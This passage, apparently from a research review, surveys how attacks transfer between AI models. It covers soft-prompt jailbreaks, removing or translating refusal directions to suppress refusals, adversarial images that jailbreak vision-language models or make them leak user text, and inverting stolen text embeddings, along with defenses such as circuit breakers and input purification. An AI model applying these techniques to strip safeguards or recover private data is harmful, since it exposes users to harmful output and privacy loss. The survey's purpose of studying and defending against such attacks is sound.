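For language models, the team used soft prompts. A model normally converts each word of a prompt into a vector, but a soft prompt supplies freely chosen vectors directly. The team placed 80 of these in front of the request and optimized them so that a model would comply with harmful requests. They then gave the same vectors to other models of the same width, since a vector with 4,096 numbers fits only a model that uses 4,096. The eight models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and formed three groups by width.

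The soft prompts mostly failed to make the other models' answers more harmful. This is weaker evidence than the result for classifiers, because the attack was unreliable even on the model it was built for. Its success varied widely over five runs with different random seeds, which Gupta and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Thirteen versions of one model

The next experiment used models that should have nearly the same axes. Gupta's group fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters separately on three collections of instructions. They saved a copy every 200 steps up to step 800 in each run, which gave 13 models including the original. Soft prompts now transferred consistently, and many worked as well on the other models as on the one they were made to attack.

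Across 100 prompts, the average cosine similarity between the vectors of any two of the 13 copies was above 0.9. For independently developed models, it was below 0.05. CKA, the similarity score that stitching researchers used, separated the two cases less clearly. It was above 0.99 for the copies but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent models.

The difference between the two measures makes sense because rotating one model's vectors doesn't affect CKA but can reduce cosine similarity to almost nothing. Cosine similarity is therefore the better guide to whether a perturbation will transfer unchanged. A pair of models with high CKA and low cosine similarity could still be vulnerable to an attacker who has a translator.

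The 13 copies share their axes, but they also have nearly the same weights and behavior, so the experiment can't show that aligned axes alone restore transfer. A cleaner test would keep the models different and add only a map between them.

### Steering vectors through a learned map

Research on steering comes close to such a test. The refusal directions that Armstrong's group translated are one kind of steering vector. Researchers usually compute steering vectors for other behaviors the same way, as a difference between two averages, and add them to a model's internal vectors to make a behavior more likely. Subtracting a steering vector, or removing each internal vector's component along it, makes the behavior less likely.

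Oozeer and colleagues transferred steering vectors between language models in a 2025 paper at the machine learning conference ICML. According to *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025), Oozeer's group mainly used a nonlinear map and reported mixed or negative results for affine ones. The group also fitted the map on the same data it used to compute the steering vectors, which makes the task easier because the map is sure to cover the direction that matters.

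Bello's group fitted affine maps on general text instead. They propose that models with the same tokenizer and training data represent inputs with one common set of features, which each model projects into its own space. If h_S = P_Sᵀu and h_T = P_Tᵀu are two models' views of a common vector u, and the source's view loses nothing of importance, then

h_T ≈ P_Tᵀ (P_Sᵀ)⁺ h_S

where (P_Sᵀ)⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. The map first reconstructs u and then projects it into the target's space.

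They tested this on Google's Gemma-2 models by fitting maps between the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions on about ten million tokens (pieces of words). For the versions trained to follow instructions, they mixed in real chat conversations. They found a refusal vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, mapped it to the other model, and used it to suppress refusals. GPT-4.1 judged whether the answers were harmless. In both directions, the mapped vector had about the same effect as the receiving model's own vector, though the test used only 15 answers at each steering strength. In a broader set of multiple-choice tests, steering the larger model with vectors mapped from the smaller one usually gave results that correlated closely with those from the larger model's own vectors.

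This is better than the 54% that Armstrong's maps recovered from ordinary questions. The models in each pair were more closely related here, and ten million tokens of varied text probably cover many more directions than 5,400 questions do. Oddly, Bello and colleagues also add the affine map's constant offset to the steering vector. A steering vector is a difference between two averages, so the offset should cancel out.

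Their other evidence for common features is less convincing, so the hypothesis rests mainly on the steering results. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a representation down into many features with one direction each, and fitted a linear map from the larger model's 16,384 feature directions to the smaller model's. The fit left an error of 114, far less than for random matrices. But if every direction has length one, as is usual, the smaller model's whole matrix has a norm of only 128, and fitting it with unrelated directions would leave an error of about 113. The random matrices probably gave a larger error because their entries were larger.

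### Maps that invent the target's direction

A successful transfer doesn't prove that the map preserved any information about the source direction. Suppose the calibration data contain only harmful and harmless prompts, which the target model represents near (−1, 0) and (1, 0). A least-squares map can only produce combinations of the target vectors it was fitted on, so all its outputs lie along the first axis, which is the target's refusal direction. The map would therefore turn almost any source direction, even a random one, into the refusal direction.

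Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found signs of this in real models. They translated refusal directions between transformers and models with quite different designs, including Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model that processes text through a running state instead of attention. Even random source directions, after translation by their ridge map, could have a cosine similarity of 0.515 to the target's refusal direction.

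They therefore added a control. They mapped a random direction in the same way and then took out whatever part of it lay along the target's refusal direction. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that led to an unsafe answer, with nothing removed from the target model and after removing each kind of direction:

| From → to | Nothing removed | Target's own direction | Mapped direction | Random control |
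|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 9 |
| Falcon-Mamba → Llama | 2.5 | 50.5 | 79 | 8 |
| Mistral → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 9.5 |
| Falcon-Mamba → Mistral | 26.5 | 50 | 60 | 27 |
| Llama → Falcon3-Mamba | 0 | 42 | 25.5 | 0 |
| Falcon3-Mamba → Llama | 2.5 | 51.5 | 55.5 | 2.5 |

The control shows that removing an arbitrary direction isn't enough to produce the effect. It doesn't show where the mapped direction came from, because the researchers removed the invented part only from the random direction. For Falcon-Mamba to Mistral, the effect had looked unspecific when they used random directions without this correction.

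An orthogonal map is a stronger test because it preserves angles, so it can't turn many unrelated directions into the same one. Bosco and Srinivasan used such a map to map a refusal direction from Llama to Falcon-Mamba. Removing the mapped direction raised Falcon-Mamba's unsafe answers to 44%, about the same as removing its own refusal direction. The effect was less specific in RWKV-6, another design without attention. Removing the mapped direction there raised unsafe answers from 3% to 55%, but removing a random one also raised them to 32%.

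Even an orthogonal map can line up two directions because of how it was fitted. If it is fitted on harmful and harmless prompts, the difference between these groups is probably among the largest in both models, and a good fit will match those differences. To test whether the models share more than this, the researchers left out one category of prompts at a time, such as discrimination or privacy, and fitted the map on the other seven. They then used the map to carry over a probe, a simple classifier that detects harmful requests from a model's internal vectors. On the omitted category, the translated probe did about as well as one trained on the target model. Both probes had lower scores on the same categories. On the hardest one, they scored 0.75 and 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs of prompts did worse in every case. This is fairly good evidence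 that the models share more than a single distinction between harmful and harmless.

Bosco and Srinivasan's map, which they call a rigid rotation, worked only after they standardized every coordinate in both models. Without this step, the refusal directions mapped from Llama and Mistral had cosine similarities of 0.68 and 0.35 to Falcon-Mamba's own, and removing them hardly changed its behavior. Standardizing raised both similarities to 0.998. Only the middle step of the procedure is a rotation, as with the maps of Maiorca's group.

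### Strengthening refusal

The same map can also be used for defense. When Bosco and Srinivasan added the mapped refusal direction to Falcon-Mamba instead of removing it, the success rate of a common jailbreak fell from 97% to 28.5% with a direction from Llama, and to 29.5% with one from Mistral. The random control had no such effect. Armstrong also used translated directions to strengthen refusal.

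Translated directions were less useful as a defense in transformers. The researchers attribute this to where they added them, which was the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. Falcon-Mamba's own direction also did better than the translated ones. In a separate test, adding it whenever a detector flagged a harmful prompt reduced the same jailbreak's success from 98% to 5%, but this was no better than giving flagged prompts a fixed refusal.

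Translation was more useful for the detector itself. With few labelled prompts for the target model, a direction translated from Llama caught 74% of harmful prompts from a category that neither detector had seen, while a direction computed from those few prompts caught 63%. Both had a false-alarm rate of 5%. Part of this advantage comes from the plentiful labelled data used to compute the original Llama direction, and a translator is attractive here because it lets the target model benefit from that data.

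Whether these maps help attackers or defenders more depends on who has access to the models' internals. Fitting a map requires the internal vectors of both models, and someone with that access can usually find and remove the target's refusal direction without a translator, at least in ordinary transformers. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore expect their method to help attackers mainly with newer designs for which tools for doing this don't yet exist.

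### Maps across many layers

The maps so far connect one chosen layer of each model, and a poor choice can spoil the result. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, let the map combine layers. For each layer l of the target model, it computes

t̂ₗ = g( Σⱼ αₗⱼ(x) sⱼ )

where sⱼ is the source model's vector at layer j and g is a small network that all layers share. The weights αₗⱼ add up to one for each target layer and depend on the input. The group trained such maps on about a thousand general conversations for 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

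Each target layer drew on a band of source layers at roughly the same relative depth. Restricting it to the single best source layer made the translation clearly worse. The native target vector nearest to a translated vector came from the same prompt in 81% to 85% of cases, depending on the relative sizes of the models, compared with 69% to 76% for the best method with a fixed pairing of layers. The improvement was largest between models from different families.

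They used the maps to suppress refusal in a model without its own steering vector. The method translates this model's vectors into the space of a model that has one, applies the steering vector there, and translates the resulting change back. On three collections of harmful requests, this produced more unsafe answers than any other translation method they tried. They treat a steering vector computed for the model itself as the upper limit.

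The maps also transferred probes that detect when a model is about to give a false answer, but these scored only 0.66 to 0.69, where guessing scores 0.5. Sudakov and colleagues warn that others could use their method to weaken safeguards, and they recommend access controls.

### Shared concepts and private quirks

A steering vector is an easy perturbation to translate because it stands for something both models represent, such as the harmfulness of a request. An optimized perturbation, such as a soft prompt, may instead exploit a quirk of the model it was built on. This makes no difference in the linear model, where the two networks compute the same function and Q⁻¹ translates every perturbation. In real networks, even an accurately translated perturbation may have no effect if the target model doesn't share the quirk it exploits. The steering experiments are therefore good evidence that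 a translator can carry attacks on shared concepts, but weaker evidence about optimized attacks.

The 2026 conference version of the paper by Gupta's group, retitled *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, reports that aligning two models' representation spaces restores transfer for internal attacks on language models too. It also suggests that mismatched interfaces between the parts of a system act as a natural defense against transfer attacks. This defense would be much weaker between two models that already have a good translator.

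## 2023–2025: adversarial images and the projector in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input. One common design joins an image encoder to a language model through a projector, which turns the encoder's output into vectors the language model can process alongside text. The projector is probably the most widely used representation translator. Gupta and colleagues note that most of the largest models instead learn from pictures and text together, but a projector can add vision to an existing language model with little compute.

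### How a projector is trained

For a picture x, the encoder E computes a set of vectors, and the projector P converts them to the width of the vectors that the language model uses for text tokens. The language model f then computes

answer = f(P(E(x)), text)

The encoder is often CLIP. In LLaVA, an early open model of this kind, the projector P was a single matrix, while MiniGPT-4 used a larger module that gave the language model 32 vectors per picture. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) reports that the developers of both models trained the projector on captioned pictures and example conversations and left the encoder unchanged.

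This is task-loss matching. The language model has no picture representation of its own for the projector to reproduce, so the projector learns to produce whatever vectors lead to the right caption or answer. As with the stitches that Balogh and Jelasity tested, nothing forces these vectors to resemble the ones the language model normally receives.

MiniGPT-4's developers also left the language model unchanged, while LLaVA's developers trained it together with the projector. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two training recipes. Two-stage training fits the projector alone and then the projector and language model together, while one-stage training fits both from the start. Earlier work had found that the two recipes give equally capable models, but the choice matters for attacks.

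### Why safety training may not cover pictures

Developers mainly use text to teach language models to refuse harmful requests. Text can only produce vectors from a fixed vocabulary, but a projector can produce many others. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) calculate that 32 words from a dictionary of 10,000 allow 10¹²⁸ combinations, while a small picture that takes up the same 32 places in MiniGPT-4 allows about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷. Pictures are also easier to optimize, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly and calculate the effect on the answer, whereas a word has to be replaced.

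Adding vision can also weaken a language model's refusals. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) gave LLaVA harmful requests with an unaltered photograph of the Eiffel Tower, and it complied with 4% of them. They suspect that training on images undid some of the safety training. This can't explain failures in MiniGPT-4, because its language model, Vicuna, is the same as the text-only version.

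### Attacks with access to the whole model

The first attacks were white-box. The attacker traced each pixel's effect through the encoder, projector and language model, and adjusted the image to make a chosen answer more likely.

Carlini's group made four models begin their answers with a given toxic phrase in every attempt. LLaVA needed the smallest image changes, averaging 0.86 compared with 2.5 to 3.9 for the others. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable, but these averages differ only by a factor of three to five.

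Text attacks available at the time made Vicuna produce toxic phrases in at most 8% of cases. That didn't show that Vicuna was safe against text attacks, because the attacks could miss solutions that existed. When Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions for GPT-2, the best text attack solved only 11% of them. They conjectured that better text attacks would succeed, and Zou's group published its transferable attack strings a month later.

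Qi's group wanted one picture that would work with many requests. They optimized it to make MiniGPT-4 produce 66 derogatory sentences, and then showed it to the model together with 40 other harmful requests. These are the percentages of answers that complied:

| Type of request | Ordinary picture | Picture changed by up to 16/255 | Picture with no limit on changes | Optimized text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
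| Attacks on social groups | 26.2 | 61.5 | 78.5 | 58.5 |
| Disinformation | 48.9 | 58.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| Violence and crime | 50.1 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| Harm to humanity as a whole | 20.0 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 26.7 |

The effect extended well beyond the content of the 66 sentences, which contained no instructions for crimes. But MiniGPT-4 was an easy target, since it often complied with harmful requests even when shown an ordinary picture. A version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat, which had more thorough safety training, was more resistant to begin with, but the white-box attack still worked on it.

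Bailey and colleagues used that same combination and pursued other goals too. Their pictures made the model output a fixed sentence, pass on the user's text in a command to send an email, or comply with harmful requests. Success rates in percent were:

| Largest change to a color value | Fixed sentence | Leaked text | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 4/255 | 94 | 80 | 76 |
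| 8/255 | 99 | 73 | 92 |
| 32/255 | 100 | 96 | 90 |
| Text attack instead of a picture | 13.5 | 0 | 82 |

A fourth goal, making the model answer as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, was harder. The attack succeeded 40% of the time with a limit of 32/255 and 85% with no limit. Another group had tried this kind of attack by giving a picture nearly the same vectors as a written instruction, but couldn't get close enough to affect the model. Bailey and colleagues also failed at this in informal tests. They instead optimized the picture until the model's output matched its output for the written instruction, so the picture's vectors could be quite unlike those of the text.

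### Attacks that need only the encoder

Many vision-language models use a publicly available encoder, so an attacker may know E without knowing P or f. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in pieces*, exploited this. They altered a harmless-looking picture x′ until CLIP gave it nearly the same representation as a picture h of something forbidden. If E(x′) ≈ E(h), then

P(E(x′)) ≈ P(E(h))

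for any ordinary projector that reads the same encoder output. The attacker doesn't need to know the projector, because it receives nearly the same input for both pictures. Shayegani and colleagues then asked a vague, harmless question about the picture, so that the harmful part of the request arrived only through the encoder.

They report high success rates on LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2. Adversarial images worked much better when they matched CLIP's representation of a harmful picture, or of a picture of harmful words, than when they matched its representation of the words as text. Although CLIP places pictures and text in one space, their representations evidently aren't interchangeable for the models that use it.

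This attack can achieve at most what the attacker could achieve by showing the picture h openly. Its success therefore suggests that the models answered questions about forbidden subjects shown in pictures, though they would have refused the same questions in text. Training a model to refuse the undisguised picture should also stop the disguised one.

*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) extends the idea to encoders that place several kinds of input in one space. ImageBind, for example, gives a picture of a dog and the sound of barking similar representations. The attack alters a picture or sound so that its representation lies close to that of any chosen input of another kind. It doesn't require knowing how the representations will be used, and it misled systems that generated images and text, classified pictures and retrieved sounds. The researchers also developed a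 version that needs no access to the target model's weights and used it against Titan, Amazon's proprietary embedding model.

### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

An image jailbreak is a picture that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Adversarial pictures transfer well between image classifiers, but Bailey's group found no sign that image jailbreaks transfer between vision-language models. Their fixed-sentence attack had a 0% success rate when they moved it from LLaVA to another model, BLIP-2, or from BLIP-2 to LLaVA. A picture optimized on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together worked on both but failed on BLIP-2.

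Schaeffer and colleagues ran a much larger test with more than 40 models. Every image worked on the model it was built for, but almost none worked on any other, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model. Attacking eight models at once produced images that worked on all eight but on no other model.

They then tested whether the attack transferred between nearly identical models. Starting from the same encoder, language model and untrained projector, they trained one model on a basic dataset and three others on the same data plus more. An adversarial image built on the first model raised the others' harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first model. Further training of a single model also weakened the attack. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.

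Schaeffer and colleagues found that an adversarial image made to attack a model with one-stage training had no effect on its two-stage counterpart, although both models started from the same components. When they made an image to attack eight close relatives of a target together, it worked almost perfectly on most targets but again failed on the two-stage model. The first stage of two-stage training changes only the projector, so the second stage in effect starts from a different projector. The group took this as strong evidence that how image features enter the language model is critical for transfer.

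They also suggest that a picture can be varied in too many ways. Their pictures had about 10 to the power of two million possible versions, compared with at most about 10¹⁰⁰ for a typical text attack. A search through that many versions can find one that works on eight models at once but not on a ninth. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one, which supports this explanation.

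### A model without a projector

*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) studies Chameleon, a model trained on pictures and text together. Chameleon has no projector and instead converts each picture into 1,024 tokens from a fixed list. This conversion involves rounding, which prevents an attacker from tracing the effect of small pixel changes. The researchers therefore trained a small network that let them bypass the rounding when optimizing their pictures.

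The first version of this bypass is a translator trained to directly match the vectors that Chameleon would normally use. Images optimized through it worked for 70% of requests while the bypass was in place, but for none when Chameleon processed them in the usual way. The attack had found images on which the translator's output differs from that of Chameleon's usual processing. With a second version, which predicted tokens instead of vectors, success fell only from 71.3% to 47.5% when the bypass was removed.

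Neither version produced pictures that transferred to other models. Their success rate was 0% on a larger Chameleon model and 10% on a version of LLaVA, which complied with 8.8% of the requests even without an attack. Optimized text reached up to 41.3% on LLaVA but only 6.3% on the larger Chameleon, which refused 98.8% of requests without an attack. The second version's failure on LLaVA is more informative about transfer than the other results, because the larger Chameleon was very hard to attack even with text, and the first version's pictures failed even on their own model without the bypass.

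### What happens after the projector

Gupta's group tried to explain these failures with their distinction between data-space and representation-space attacks. They first checked whether the language models in these systems were vulnerable to transfer attacks. They optimized text on pairs of models from Prismatic, the suite that Schaeffer's group had mainly used, and tested it without an image on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Transfer was somewhat better between models that shared a language model, but sharing an image encoder made little difference.

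Gupta and colleagues then compared how the models represented 100 small photographs. Right after the projector, no two models' vectors had high cosine similarity. By the last layer, models built on the same language model represented the photographs very similarly. They concluded that projectors give each model its own way of representing images, and that image jailbreaks therefore behave like attacks on internal vectors, which rarely transfer between models.

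They also extracted features from before the projector but did not report how similar those features were. Two models with the same unchanged encoder have identical features at that point, so any difference after the projector must come from the projector. If the encoders differ, the features may already differ before the projector.

To bypass the projector, the group optimized perturbations directly on its output vectors. These perturbations did transfer to other models. This fits the group's results with soft prompts, which transferred between fine-tuned copies of one model but mostly failed to transfer between unrelated language models. It would be more surprising if the perturbations transferred between unrelated language models too. An attacker who can only supply an image can't carry out this attack.

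Different axes alone can't explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer between models, because in the linear model of transfer they don't change how a network responds to an altered picture. The vision-language models must therefore also respond differently to the attacked pictures. These differences could arise on inputs that the projectors' training data barely cover.

Suppose two systems have the same encoder and language model but different projectors. The encoder represents each picture as two numbers, (p, q), and the projector turns these into a single number, z, which the language model takes as input. The model labels the picture a cat if z is positive and a dog if z is negative, and it stops refusing harmful requests if z is above 2. In ordinary pictures, p lies between −1 and 1 and q is almost zero. One projector computes z = p + 4q and the other computes z = p − 4q, so both systems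 handle ordinary pictures equally well.

An attacker optimizes a picture on the first system until p = 0.5 and q = 0.5. The first system gets z = 2.5 and complies, while the second gets z = −1.5 and refuses. If the attacker instead alters a cat picture until the encoder gives it a typical dog's representation, (−1, 0), both systems get z = −1 and call it a dog. The first attack depends on a direction that training barely constrained, while the second uses a representation that both projectors handle correctly.

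The projector explanation has two gaps. First, Chameleon has no projector, yet its image jailbreaks didn't transfer either. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the Chameleon models also represent pictures differently from one another, but they didn't test this. Second, for some groups of Prismatic models, CKA was high right after the projector even though cosine similarity was low. Those models may differ partly by a rotation, which a translator could undo.

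### Misreading a picture and failing to refuse

Bailey and colleagues help to reconcile these results by distinguishing attacks that change what a picture appears to show from attacks that hide instructions in it. They note that two other groups, one led by Zhao and one by Dong, had built attacks that changed what a picture appeared to show and transferred to models the groups had no access to. Bailey's own attacks, which hid instructions, did not transfer.

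A shared encoder explains part of this difference. Attacks on understanding can work on the encoder alone, and every system that uses the encoder then receives the same wrong representation. In Schaeffer's experiments, a shared encoder was not enough for attacks on refusal to transfer, because the search also exploited the particular projector and language model. But the attack on Titan shows that attacks on understanding don't always require access to the victim's encoder. The goal of an attack may also matter, since every competent model represents "this is a dog", while a hidden instruction may depend on quirks of one model.

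The image attack by Shayegani et al. belongs to both kinds. It changes how the model interprets the image, so the model fails to refuse.

Qi and colleagues found an intermediate case. They measured how often models continued difficult prompts with toxic text, and tried each picture on three models. The percentages of toxic outputs were:

| Picture built on | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
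| No attack | 34.8 | 34.2 | 9.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 17.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4 | 61.3 | 20.6 |
| LLaVA | 44.8 | 46.5 | 52.3 |

Transfer was strongest between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which both use an unchanged Vicuna. The table gives the best of four pictures for each pair, so a typical picture would do worse. Getting a model to produce toxic text is also easier than getting it to comply with arbitrary harmful requests. Gupta's group points out that studies reporting transfer generally had an easier goal like this one, targeted one specific output, or changed the picture in ways a person would recognize. It is unclear which of these differences matters most.

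### Defenses against altered pictures

Several defenses try to clean a picture before the encoder processes it. Qi's group added noise and then removed it with an image generator. This cut MiniGPT-4's rate of toxic output from 54–67% to 30–50%, mostly close to the 35% measured without an attack. They warn that an attacker who takes the defense into account might still succeed. Bailey and colleagues tried random noise and JPEG compression. Patches optimized to work anywhere in a picture still worked under high levels of both, even though they had not been optimized against either defense.

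*Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) counters attacks on shared embedding spaces by using a generative model to produce several reconstructions of the input and combining the results. On ImageBind, this reduced the success of adversarial illusions to nearly zero.

Rando and colleagues tested circuit breakers on Chameleon. This defense trains a model to disrupt its own internal representations when it begins to produce harmful text. Although the training used only text, it cut the success rate of pictures optimized for single requests from about 70% to at most 3.8%. Pictures meant to work with any request still succeeded up to 10% of the time, and the defense often made Chameleon produce gibberish. But the result shows that safety training on text can extend to pictures, at least in a model that turns both into tokens. The same training might protect a model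 with a projector less well, because the projector's output isn't limited to a fixed list of vectors.

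## 2023–2026: translating text embeddings to read stolen vectors

A text encoder turns a sentence or paragraph into a single vector, its embedding. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Companies store the embeddings of their documents in vector databases. A search program embeds the query with the same encoder and returns the documents whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the query's vector.

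Embedding inversion reconstructs a text from its vector. It therefore threatens organizations that delete the text and keep only the vectors because they assume the vectors reveal little. Most inversion methods require access to the encoder that produced the vectors, but an attacker who doesn't know the encoder can use a translator to convert the stolen vectors into those of an encoder they have.

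### Reading a text from its vector

The best-known inversion method is Vec2Text, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023. One language model generates an initial guess at the text from the stolen vector. A second model revises the guess, using the guess itself, its embedding, the stolen vector and the difference between the two vectors. This revision repeats until the guess's embedding stops getting closer to the stolen vector. In its best setting, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

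Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text on newer encoders and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. It recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general instructions word for word from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, compared with 14.8% and 11.1% from GTR, an older open encoder. Many health prompts follow stock patterns, which may have made them easier to recover.

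Vec2Text needs the encoder to embed millions of training texts and then to embed every guess. Hiding the name of a public encoder is not enough to prevent the attack. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) identifies a search system's encoder from the documents the system returns. The attacker runs the same query through each candidate encoder on the same public documents, and rules out any candidate whose results differ from the system's. This can't identify a private encoder, because it wouldn't be among the candidates.

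### A translator fitted on pairs

The first translator in this section, *Vec2Vec* (Gao, 2023), was built for the harmless purpose of searching databases made with OpenAI's text-ada-002 without paying for OpenAI's service. Gao embedded 50,000 Amazon food reviews with both text-ada-002 and MPNet, a free encoder, and trained a small network to convert MPNet's 768-number vectors into OpenAI's 1,536-number vectors. On 10,000 held-out reviews, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.932 to the real ones.

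Gao then compared a few searches by hand. For "ramen noodles", the translated query worked about as well as a real embedding. It did worse for "the dog food was expired", although the real embedding also did poorly on such queries. These few searches are weak evidence, but a small translation error could well preserve the topic and lose the detail that the food had expired.

A high average cosine is also easier to achieve than it looks. Suppose a translator ignores its input and always returns the direction of the average embedding, m. If every embedding v has length one, the translator's average cosine similarity to the correct vectors is

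average of (v · m) / ‖m‖ = ‖m‖

The cosine similarity between a translated vector and its target is large whenever the encoder's vectors all point in roughly the same direction, as they do in many encoders. A better test is whether each translated vector lies closer to its own target than to the vectors of other texts.

### How vec2vec works without pairs

Gao's method requires embeddings of the same texts from both encoders. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, May 2025) introduced vec2vec, a method that doesn't require them and, despite its name, is unrelated to Gao's network. The attacker has a collection of vectors from an unknown encoder, can run a different, known encoder on any text, and knows roughly what kind of documents are hidden, such as English text.

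Two input adapters, A₁ and A₂, convert the vectors of the unknown and the known encoder into a shared latent space. A common network T processes them there, and two output adapters, B₁ and B₂, convert the result back into either encoder's format. The translation of an unknown vector x is

F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x)))

The reverse translation of a known vector y is F₂(y) = B₁(T(A₂(y))). Training combines four losses:

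- Adversarial loss. Additional networks, called discriminators, learn to tell translated vectors from native ones, and the translator learns to fool them. Other discriminators do the same in the latent space, where vectors from the two encoders should look alike. "Adversarial" refers here to this contest between networks.
- Reconstruction. A vector that enters the latent space and returns to its own format should be unchanged, so the loss is ‖B₁(T(A₁(x))) − x‖², with a matching term for y.
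- Cycle consistency. A vector translated to the other encoder and back should also be unchanged, which gives ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖² and a matching term for y.
- Preservation of distances. This loss compares the dot products between translated vectors with those between native vectors, and penalizes differences.

With the adversarial loss alone, a translator could make serious mistakes, such as swapping all sports texts with cooking texts, and still produce vectors that look like the target encoder's own. Cycle consistency might not prevent this, because the reverse translation could swap them back. The distance loss is meant to prevent it. If texts about travel lie closer to sports than to cooking in both encoders, swapping only sports and cooking changes their distances to the travel texts.

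When Jha's group removed the distance loss, the cycle loss or the latent discriminators, the share of correct matches between two encoders fell from 91% to zero. This is weaker evidence that those parts are necessary than it seems, because training is very unstable. In a separate test, only 3 of 15 random starts succeeded within a fixed training time for unrelated encoders, compared with 14 of 15 for related ones. If the group ran each of its five reduced versions once, and each was as likely to fail as the unrelated encoders were, all five would fail about a third of the time even if the changes made no difference.

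The main results come from the best of several starts. A real attacker would have to choose among them without knowing the correct matches.

### Matching 8,192 texts

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million passages per encoder from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. The two encoders' sets shared no passages. To test a translator, they ranked the target encoder's vectors for 8,192 texts by similarity to each translated vector. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases where the correct vector ranked first. Random guessing would give the correct vector a mean rank of about 4,096.

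"Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings" compared vec2vec with leaving the vectors unchanged and with optimal transport, which matches two sets of points. Optimal transport had an easier task because it received vectors of the same texts from both encoders.

| From → to | Method | Cosine | Top-1 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite → GTR | vec2vec | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.19 |
| | Unchanged | −0.03 | 0.00 | 4,169 |
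| | Optimal transport | 0.70 | 0.00 | 2,774 |
| GTR → E5 | vec2vec | 0.83 | 0.84 | 2.88 |
| | Unchanged | 0.03 | 0.00 | 4,083 |
| | Optimal transport | 0.83 | 0.00 | 3,888 |
| GTE → Stella | vec2vec | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Unchanged | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Optimal transport | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When translating from GTR to E5, optimal transport had the same average cosine similarity as vec2vec but matched texts hardly better than chance. It outputs a blend of native vectors, which is probably close to the average vector.

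GTE, Stella and E5 all build on the language model BERT, and their vectors matched perfectly or almost perfectly without translation. Keeping an encoder from this family secret may therefore not protect its vectors, even from an attacker without a translator.

### Unfamiliar text, distant encoders and small databases

The same translators, fitted on Natural Questions, did worse on text of other kinds. Top-1 accuracy was:

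| From → to | Natural Questions | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite → GTR | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Granite → GTE | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| GTR → E5 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| E5 → GTE | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| GTE → Stella | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The tweets were an easier test because there were only 800 candidates. On medical records, translating from E5 to GTE lowered the share of vectors that matched, which was 98% without translation. Even the worst translator preserved some information, since the correct record ranked 1,414th out of 8,192 on average.

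These experiments don't quite reproduce the theft of a medical database. The translators learned from the unknown encoder's vectors for Wikipedia text, which a thief wouldn't have. The thief could train on the stolen medical vectors instead, but would need similar texts to embed with the known encoder. This might work better or worse than the tested setup.

Translation was also less accurate for the picture-and-text model CLIP. Granite vectors translated to CLIP matched 35% of the time, and GTE vectors almost never did. Translation worked better for Qwen, a much larger text encoder. GTE vectors translated to Qwen matched 92% of the time, although among only 1,024 candidates.

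The size of the stolen database matters too. Translation to GTR matched 92% of texts with a million GTE vectors, 81% with 50,000, and only 1% with 10,000. The attacker can always make more vectors with the known encoder, so only the unknown encoder's vectors were limited.

### What the translated vectors revealed

Jha's group first tried to infer attributes of the documents. They embedded 2,673 disease descriptions with the known encoder and picked the ten closest to each medical record's translated embedding. Between encoders from different families, at least one of the ten was correct for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% without translation and 76% to 100% with the real target embeddings.

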